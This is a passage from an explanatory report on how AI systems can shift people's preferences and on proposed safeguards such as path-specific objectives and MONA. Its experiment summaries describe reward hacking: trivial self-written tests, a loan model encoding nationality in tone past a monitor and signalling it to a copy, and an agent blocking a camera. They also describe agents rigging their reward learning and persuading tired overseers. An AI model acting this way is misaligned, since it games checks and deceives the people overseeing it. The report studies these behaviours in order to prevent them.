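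Serving a person's initial preferences can lead an AI to obstruct harmless experiments. Carroll and colleagues imagine a player of the cooking game Overcooked who likes delivering soup but comes to enjoy whatever task they do. A robot that serves the player's initial taste has a reason to stop them from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise the score, because they might start to like doing it.

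Serving only the initial self can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He will pursue this only if his assistant encourages him, and once he is a poet he hates it. Under his initial reward function, the best policy is to encourage him for as long as possible. As a poet, he would rate his life at −10 a step, but those ratings don't count, however low they are. The AI gains nothing from his change in preferences, which is a side effect of giving him the life he wanted, so cutting the causal path from his preferences to the reward would not prevent the change.

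Final reward leads to a stranger plan, in which the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops doing so. Stopping appears to restore the ambition he will use to judge the whole period.

### Giving every version a veto

The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, requires that

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

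where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that version $\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other passing policy beats for some version without being worse for another. This never requires comparing one version's points with another's.

The paper's example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that either career is better than staying undecided. The AI may therefore encourage Taylor towards either one. The rule doesn't determine which, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide a person's career.

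It also gives a veto to versions of a person that only manipulation could produce. The more ways an AI could change someone, the more vetoes there are and the less the AI may do. In Bob's case, the AI may not act at all.

### What a longer horizon changes

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether shortening an AI's planning horizon reduces its incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system that plans five steps ahead can't carry out a ten-step plan to change someone. It also gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial losses, as in Bob's case. But it can also lead the system to account for long-term losses from influence that it would miss with a short horizon.

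They prove a theorem about the second effect. It covers finite cases without chance in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. Suppose that, in the long run, the average real-time reward per step is higher after the change than the best average available without it:

$$\bar{r}_{\text{changed}} - \bar{r}_{\text{unchanged}} > \epsilon > 0$$

Then, over a long enough horizon, every best policy changes the person, because causing the change loses a fixed amount while the advantage grows by about $\epsilon$ or more with every step. The earlier example of a recommender that could shift a user's taste follows this pattern. The theorem applies whether or not the change is good for the person, so a patient tutor would meet its conditions as easily as a manipulator.

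Clickbait shows the third effect. In a made-up example, a reader who trusts a site gives 8 points to a clickbait headline and 5 to real news, but after clickbait the next item earns only 1, whatever it is. A recommender that looks one step ahead picks clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 9, while news followed by clickbait earns 13. So a recommender with a fixed end date would show clickbait only at the last step, and one that always plans two steps ahead would keep postponing it.

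YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that this could make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addictive habits that take many steps to form. They also construct a case in which influence is best only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so designers can't rely on any simple rule about horizon length.

The next table shows the best policies that Carroll and colleagues derive for their three examples. Bob starts with his original outlook, the reader starts out trusting the site, and the horizon in the real-time row is at least three steps.

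| Objective | Bob | Derek | News site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show the videos | Leave him alone | News until the last step |
| Final | Show the videos | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
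| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

(Privileged reward is missing because its result depends on which version is chosen.) Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid a bad result in all three cases. Both show news every time, which counts as inaction because news is the site's default.

Myopia is also hard to verify. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses only the next video, but its predictions depend on what it will show afterwards, and engineers keep retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process produces the same policy as planning the whole session. Real predictions are less accurate, and platforms also filter and reorder the recommendations, so nobody knows how close commercial systems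 come to that policy.

### Which objectives current systems pursue

Carroll and colleagues match existing training methods to the eight objectives. The closest match is between recommenders that use reinforcement learning and real-time reward, because these systems add up clicks, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The penalised recommender in their 2022 paper combines real-time, initial and natural-shift reward.

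RLHF is harder to classify, and they put it under three objectives. If each word of an answer counts as a step, the rater judges the answer after reading all of it, which resembles final reward. An answer that wins the rater over with flattery then gets credit from someone it has already influenced. If each reply counts as a step, the same training is myopic. If engineers fit a reward model and then use it to score long simulated conversations, as with Charlie's therapy chatbot, the objective is initial reward.

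These matches depend on three simplifications: the situation reveals the judge's cognitive state, everyone changes according to the same rules, and training covers the situations the system will later face. Without them, Carroll and colleagues expect the system to serve an arbitrary mixture of different people in different moods, which they think is unlikely to be better. That seems a fair guess, but it means the formulas don't exactly describe any deployed system.

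In RLHF, the judge is also usually a paid rater, so an incentive to influence the judge doesn't necessarily give the AI an incentive to influence users. It did in Williams and colleagues' experiments, where the users were the judges.

### Whose judgement has authority

Carroll and colleagues recount that the philosopher Derek Parfit rejected judging a life from outside time, because every judgement is made at a particular moment. Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposes a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves want. This avoids giving one self all the authority, but somebody must set the weights. Carroll and colleagues note that a person who changed the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

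Other proposals concern when it is legitimate to nudge someone. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that they are better off. Bob's conversion would pass this test, since he is delighted with the videos once he believes them. Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge may have produced the later approval, and asks for approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends this idea to policies with many steps.

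The stricter test also has a drawback, as another example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The numbers and the rules of change are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana, and no objective that depends only on those numbers and rules can do both.

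One could object that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes the two cases. Conspiracy videos presumably give Bob false beliefs, while exercise doesn't mislead Diana, so a model that tracked beliefs separately could treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might help but doubt that designers could include everything relevant. Even if they could, someone would have to decide whether only false beliefs disqualify a judge or tiredness does too.

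How a change comes about may matter too. A person might be willing to lose their faith through years of reading but not through a targeted campaign, even if they ended up with the same convictions. The dynamic-reward model can't directly represent this preference, because its reward functions score situations and actions but not changes from one reward function to another.

The difficulty is therefore in choosing the objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen one, they can mechanically rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward, provided that the description of the situation includes the whole history, but this doesn't help them make the choice. They also assume throughout that the AI already knows every reward function a person could have and how each arises, so better data about people would not remove the disagreement between Bob's two selves.

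### How much people change without an AI

So far, this report has treated a change in someone's ratings as a change in what they want. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them at that moment, so hunger, tiredness or a passing mood can change it.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's moral judgements vary when no AI is influencing them. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs appeared twice in every session,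 with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

People departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time on average, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

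The averages hide large differences between people. About a third of participants were relatively stable on both measures, and they tended to rely increasingly on the features they cared about most. A slightly larger group was relatively unstable on both, and its members kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. A neural network trained on a person's own answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random answers. But in three of four tests, the errors for this group also increased as people answered more questions after the network was trained. Constant randomness would not cause that increase, so some of these people had probably changed how they decided.

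Whether an AI should follow such a change depends on what caused it. People who come to rely on fewer features may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired of the questions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from people's choices alone and need to ask them for their reasons. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients over a few days, so the study can't show how much a doctor's views change over a career.

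These results raise difficulties for several of the eight objectives. Initial reward would permanently bind the AI to answers that a person might not have repeated an hour later. ParetoUD would treat every passing mood as grounds for a veto if the learning method misclassified it as a new set of preferences.

### Proposals to govern the change itself

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it changes that person. It should not set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values, lead them somewhere they will later regret, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. It also has an influence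 budget $B$:

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq B$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline $\pi_0$. A second limit caps the change at any one step. The baseline can be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor in the case of an educational AI.

Combining several limits could work better than using any one alone. Bob would not regret his conversion, so the rule about regret would permit it, but the rule about factual beliefs would probably forbid it. That rule would not stop the AI from nudging Diana. The budget compares averages, so a policy that pushed someone to one extreme or the other with equal probability could count as no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares whole distributions and would detect this influence. Kanwal and Tran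 present a sketch with no experiments, and leave the distance, the baseline and the size of the budget open. They acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements and say they aim to make them explicit.

Researchers at Google DeepMind worry more about AI that prevents change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user with values $V$, an assistant's estimate $M$ of those values, and the values $E$ that would currently serve the user best in their society:

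$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot{M} = \lambda(V - M)$$

The dots stand for rates of change. The assistant pulls the user towards its estimate with strength $\alpha$, the user learns from society at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$. Because the estimate is built from the user's past, it always lags behind. If $E$ moves at a constant speed, the user ends up trailing it by

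$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w} \text{ steps}$$

With the default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), that is 40 steps, compared with 20 for a user the assistant doesn't influence. At $\alpha = 0.4$, it is 100 steps. The assistant's estimate trails the user by only 10 steps in every case, so the assistant seems to understand the user well, and the user has little reason to stop using it. In simulations, a stronger pull also slowed people's recovery from sudden changes in social norms. If institutions follow what people value, the whole society changes more slowly.

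The model assumes the pull towards past values, so it can't show that real assistants exert one. Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the pull whenever the user's values are far from $E$. They make no ethical claim for $E$ and accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. But the assistant would have to know which values suit the society, and it would treat a dissident as someone who needs to catch up. Faster updating doesn't require that knowledge, and raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the default lag from 40 steps to 24. But an assistant that quickly adopted its user's latest values would also follow Bob into conspiracy theories, regardless of who had led him to them.

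## Planning as though the person could not be changed

If designers can't decide which version of Bob an AI should serve, they can at least stop it from planning to change him. One way is to give it a deliberately false model of people. The AI plans in an imagined world that works like the real one, except that nothing it does affects the person's preferences. In the earlier taste example, a recommender that planned this way would serve the taste the user already has.

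*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* generalizes this idea. Designers first decide which parts of the world are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward function for them and that deliberately trying to change them could easily do harm. A user's political views are delicate, and so is a share price if the law forbids a trading system to move it on purpose. The bandwidth that a recommender's videos use is not delicate, because a company can put a price on it.

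### Cutting the path

An ordinary planner values an action $a$ by the return $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is the state of the delicate part after that action. A path-specific objective values it by

$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

where $\bar{a}$ is a default action. In the imagined world, a user's preferences still determine what they click on, and the AI's action still affects everything else. The calculation leaves out only the routes by which the action could change the preferences. No path then runs from the decision through the preferences to the reward, so the AI has no instrumental control incentive on them.

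Designers can fill in $Z_{\bar{a}}$ by simulating how the person would develop under a policy they trust, by writing a rule for how such people usually change, or by keeping the person's current preferences fixed. Planning this way also removes the incentive for Carroll and colleagues' cooking robot to keep a player away from the onions, because the robot would not predict a change in taste that it could prevent.

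In the paper's worked example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is too slow and earns only 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The agent can barge the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short way. The agent plans in an imagined world where the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so barging is useless and the agent goes the long way.

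| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward if barging cost 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column shows the result as measured by a reward function that penalises barging. A designer could easily write that penalty here, but could not easily write one for something like political views. The path-specific agent behaves well without the penalty.

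The agent in the last row sometimes pushes the person aside by accident. It then deliberately takes the short route, since the person is no longer blocking it. According to the paper, this is desirable in many cases because the agent adapts to changes it did not plan.

Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that a recommender tied to an old model of a user would miss real changes in the user's interests. Designers can partly answer this objection by freezing the preferences at their current state each time the recommender makes a decision. A user who takes up running will then get running videos, but the recommender never plans to turn anyone into a runner. It will also follow any changes that its own earlier recommendations happened to cause.

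### Slower drift in a news recommender

The paper also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where users become more interested in whatever they see. It treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, on the view that a site may win loyalty by giving good service. The method changed only the scores that population-based training used, every ten steps, to decide which recommenders to copy. It scored each recommender as if users still had their original interests, or the interests they would have had after random recommendations, or interests that followed a simple rule in which each user's interest in their favourite topic slowly grew.

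Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation version slightly ahead. None noticeably reduced accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15% to the training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, looked effective at first but eventually led to more drift because it made the recommenders more accurate.

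The drift slowed but did not stop. Even random recommendations changed users somewhat, and an accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing each user the same topic. Users clicked on that topic, so the recommender repeated it even without an incentive to change them.

### Indifferent to the person, not careful

Removing an AI's incentive to influence a person makes the AI safe only if actions that aren't aimed at the person rarely harm them. The paper calls this property stability and compares something stable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but would survive being used as a mallet.

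Adding another path to the ice-cream example shows what happens without stability. Suppose there is a towpath that earns 2, but anyone who takes it will knock the person into the river. In the imagined world the person stays where they are, so the towpath looks better than the long way round, and the agent takes it. It would also have no reason to pull the person out afterwards. Similarly, if the posts a user finds most interesting today are also the ones most likely to radicalise them, a recommender that plans as though the user's preferences were frozen will show those posts.

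The paper suggests that political views may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many sides try to influence them. It adds that stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this stability, because people who switched to the platform's algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions, whether or not this helped the algorithm meet its objective.

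Ward's assumption that people want similar things gives an assistant a reason to leave other people alone, but that reason weakens as the assistant learns. Ward also warns that such an assistant might interrogate people for as much information as possible. Planning as though the person could not be changed avoids both problems, but it never gives the AI a reason to be careful about how it affects people.

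### What designers have to know

To cut the right path, designers need a correct graph of what affects what, and they must observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard for beliefs and preferences. They also need to predict what would happen if a world that has responded to the AI contained a person who has developed as if the AI had acted differently. No real person is ever in that position, so no experiment can measure the result beyond a single step. Designers can compute it directly in a simulator, but elsewhere they have to rely on further assumptions.

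Researchers could recalculate the scores in the news experiment because the simulation stored every user's interests. Training on real clicks would again let the system earn reward by changing users' interests. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues proposed that engineers reward the clicks predicted for a user whose interests had not changed.

That prediction can go wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose a recommender turns some users into keen runners, who then subscribe to running channels. Engineers use their predictor to estimate what these users would click on if their tastes had stayed the same, but leave the subscriptions in place. The training data includes hardly anyone who has those subscriptions but no interest in running, so the predictor may have learned to predict clicks from the subscriptions alone. If so, resetting the tastes doesn't change the prediction, and the recommender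 still earns reward for turning users into runners. Engineers could fit the predictor only to each user's first session, before the recommender had much effect, but they would lose most of their data.

Planning as though the person could not be changed also removes the incentive for good influence. Suppose a tutor program gets a reward of 1 for each practice question a pupil answers correctly. The pupil gets 40% right now and would get 80% right after one explanation, which takes one step. Over ten steps, asking only questions earns an average of 10 × 0.4 = 4, while explaining first earns 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. If the program plans as though the pupil can't change, it calculates that explaining first would earn only 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, so it never explains because asking only questions appears to earn more.

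Designers could treat the pupil's knowledge as ordinary and only their values as delicate. That should work for a lesson on fractions, but a history lesson may well change the pupil's values as well as their knowledge. The paper acknowledges that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question.

### Learning a goal without choosing it

An AI that learns its goal from people can also gain by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies AIs that learn a reward function while acting on it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the reward is 10 for banking if the goal is "banker", but only 1 for medicine if the goal is "doctor".

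They call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function and the AI can only discover those facts. Formally, after any history $h$ of actions and observations,

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $R$ is a reward function and $\mu$ is a possible environment. A process is unriggable if the AI can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still be open to influence.

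The same rule, "ask a parent", can fall into any of these categories, depending on the parents.

| What the parents would say | The process is | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent will do |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The child can ask whichever parent is more convenient |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask |

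In the last case, the child will ask the mother even if doing so loses 1 point whichever career is right, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

An unriggable process can fail badly too. Suppose a coin decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI should win with whichever side it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. The chance that its goal will be "white should win" is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI swaps the goals.

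They also trained simple agents on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and an agent that hadn't asked either parent treated both careers as equally likely. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It went straight for the banker's money, expecting a reward of 4.9, but earned −0.1 under the reward function its parents would have given it. An assistant with this kind of incentive might avoid asking a question because the answer would be inconvenient.

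Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the AI's influence. An AI whose goal is whatever someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself, but forging it gains the AI nothing if the goal is what the person would have written had nobody switched the AI on. In the case where both parents would say "doctor", an agent whose goal was what the mother would have said went straight to the doctor's square and earned 0.9.

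This remedy works for any learning process, but it limits how people can correct the AI. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. If a person learns from working with the AI that they want something else, they couldn't update its goal, because they would not have learned this if the AI had stayed off.

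### One step at a time

Designers can also cut every path that runs through the future, instead of only those through a person's preferences. A system that counts only its next reward does this, but it may be too short-sighted to be useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore the missing foresight through an overseer. In their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the AI chooses the action that maximises

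$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer must judge without seeing what the action led to. The AI therefore gets credit for future benefits only if the overseer can foresee them. This allows some of the good influence that a frozen model of the person rules out, since an overseer who expects an explanation to help a pupil can approve it.

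The method targets reward hacking, in which an AI earns high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and gave both the same feedback in the main comparison.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them but failed on independent tests. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on the independent ones.

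Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code then scores 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests or 1.0 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours trivial tests, by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA counts only the 0.9 when the model chooses its tests, so training doesn't push the model towards or away from trivial ones, as in the ice-cream example.

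In the second setting, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect the model's performance.

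In the third experiment, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. When trained with a long horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in two blocks, but when trained with MONA it pushed in only one.

### What the overseer's foresight costs

MONA gives up plans that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can match the best possible policy if the overseer's foresight is perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval reflects how well that expert would do from the next situation onwards. In practice, they expect it to earn less measured reward than ordinary training.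 They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour. A company that compared methods by measured reward would rarely choose MONA, even for tasks like the programming one, where it produced better code.

One way to improve the overseer's foresight is to show them what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting by having a fixed copy of the model finish each decision and using the result as approval. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary.

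MONA conflicts with Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings. Hindsight ratings discourage false claims, but MONA would not, because a false claim can earn approval in a single step. However, hindsight ratings also reward any plan whose outcome looks good, including plans the rater doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval independent of outcomes and deal with single-step deception by other means. That seems safer for an agent that can take many steps unobserved, but a shopper buying a television is probably better off with hindsight ratings.

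In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with one learned from examples. In the data released with the original study, a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the network never did this and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath's best learned overseer also prevented the hack, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would be safe after full training. Heath suggests recommenders as a future test and expects the main difficulty to be making approval reflect what is good for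 users, not just engagement.

### The influence that remains

A MONA agent still gains by influencing its overseer within the current step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. It no longer gains by preparing the overseer for later steps, for example by building trust that it could exploit next week. But influence within a single step can still do harm, as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbots showed. Letting the agent explain its action helps the overseer judge the action, but also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade them.

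Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. How large a step an overseer can evaluate depends partly on the overseer's condition. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tired overseers may quickly approve plans if the reasons sound fluent, and that training for approval can then reinforce the conditions that weaken their judgement. MONA removes the reward for wearing an overseer down over many steps, but an agent that meets an already tired overseer can still earn approval with a bad argument that sounds fluent. The three original MONA experiments did not test this, because programs supplied the feedback.

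As with recommenders, long-term incentives could return if a company trained several agents with MONA and kept the one with the best record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that companies often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. An agent could lower its disapproval rate by making its users easier to please.
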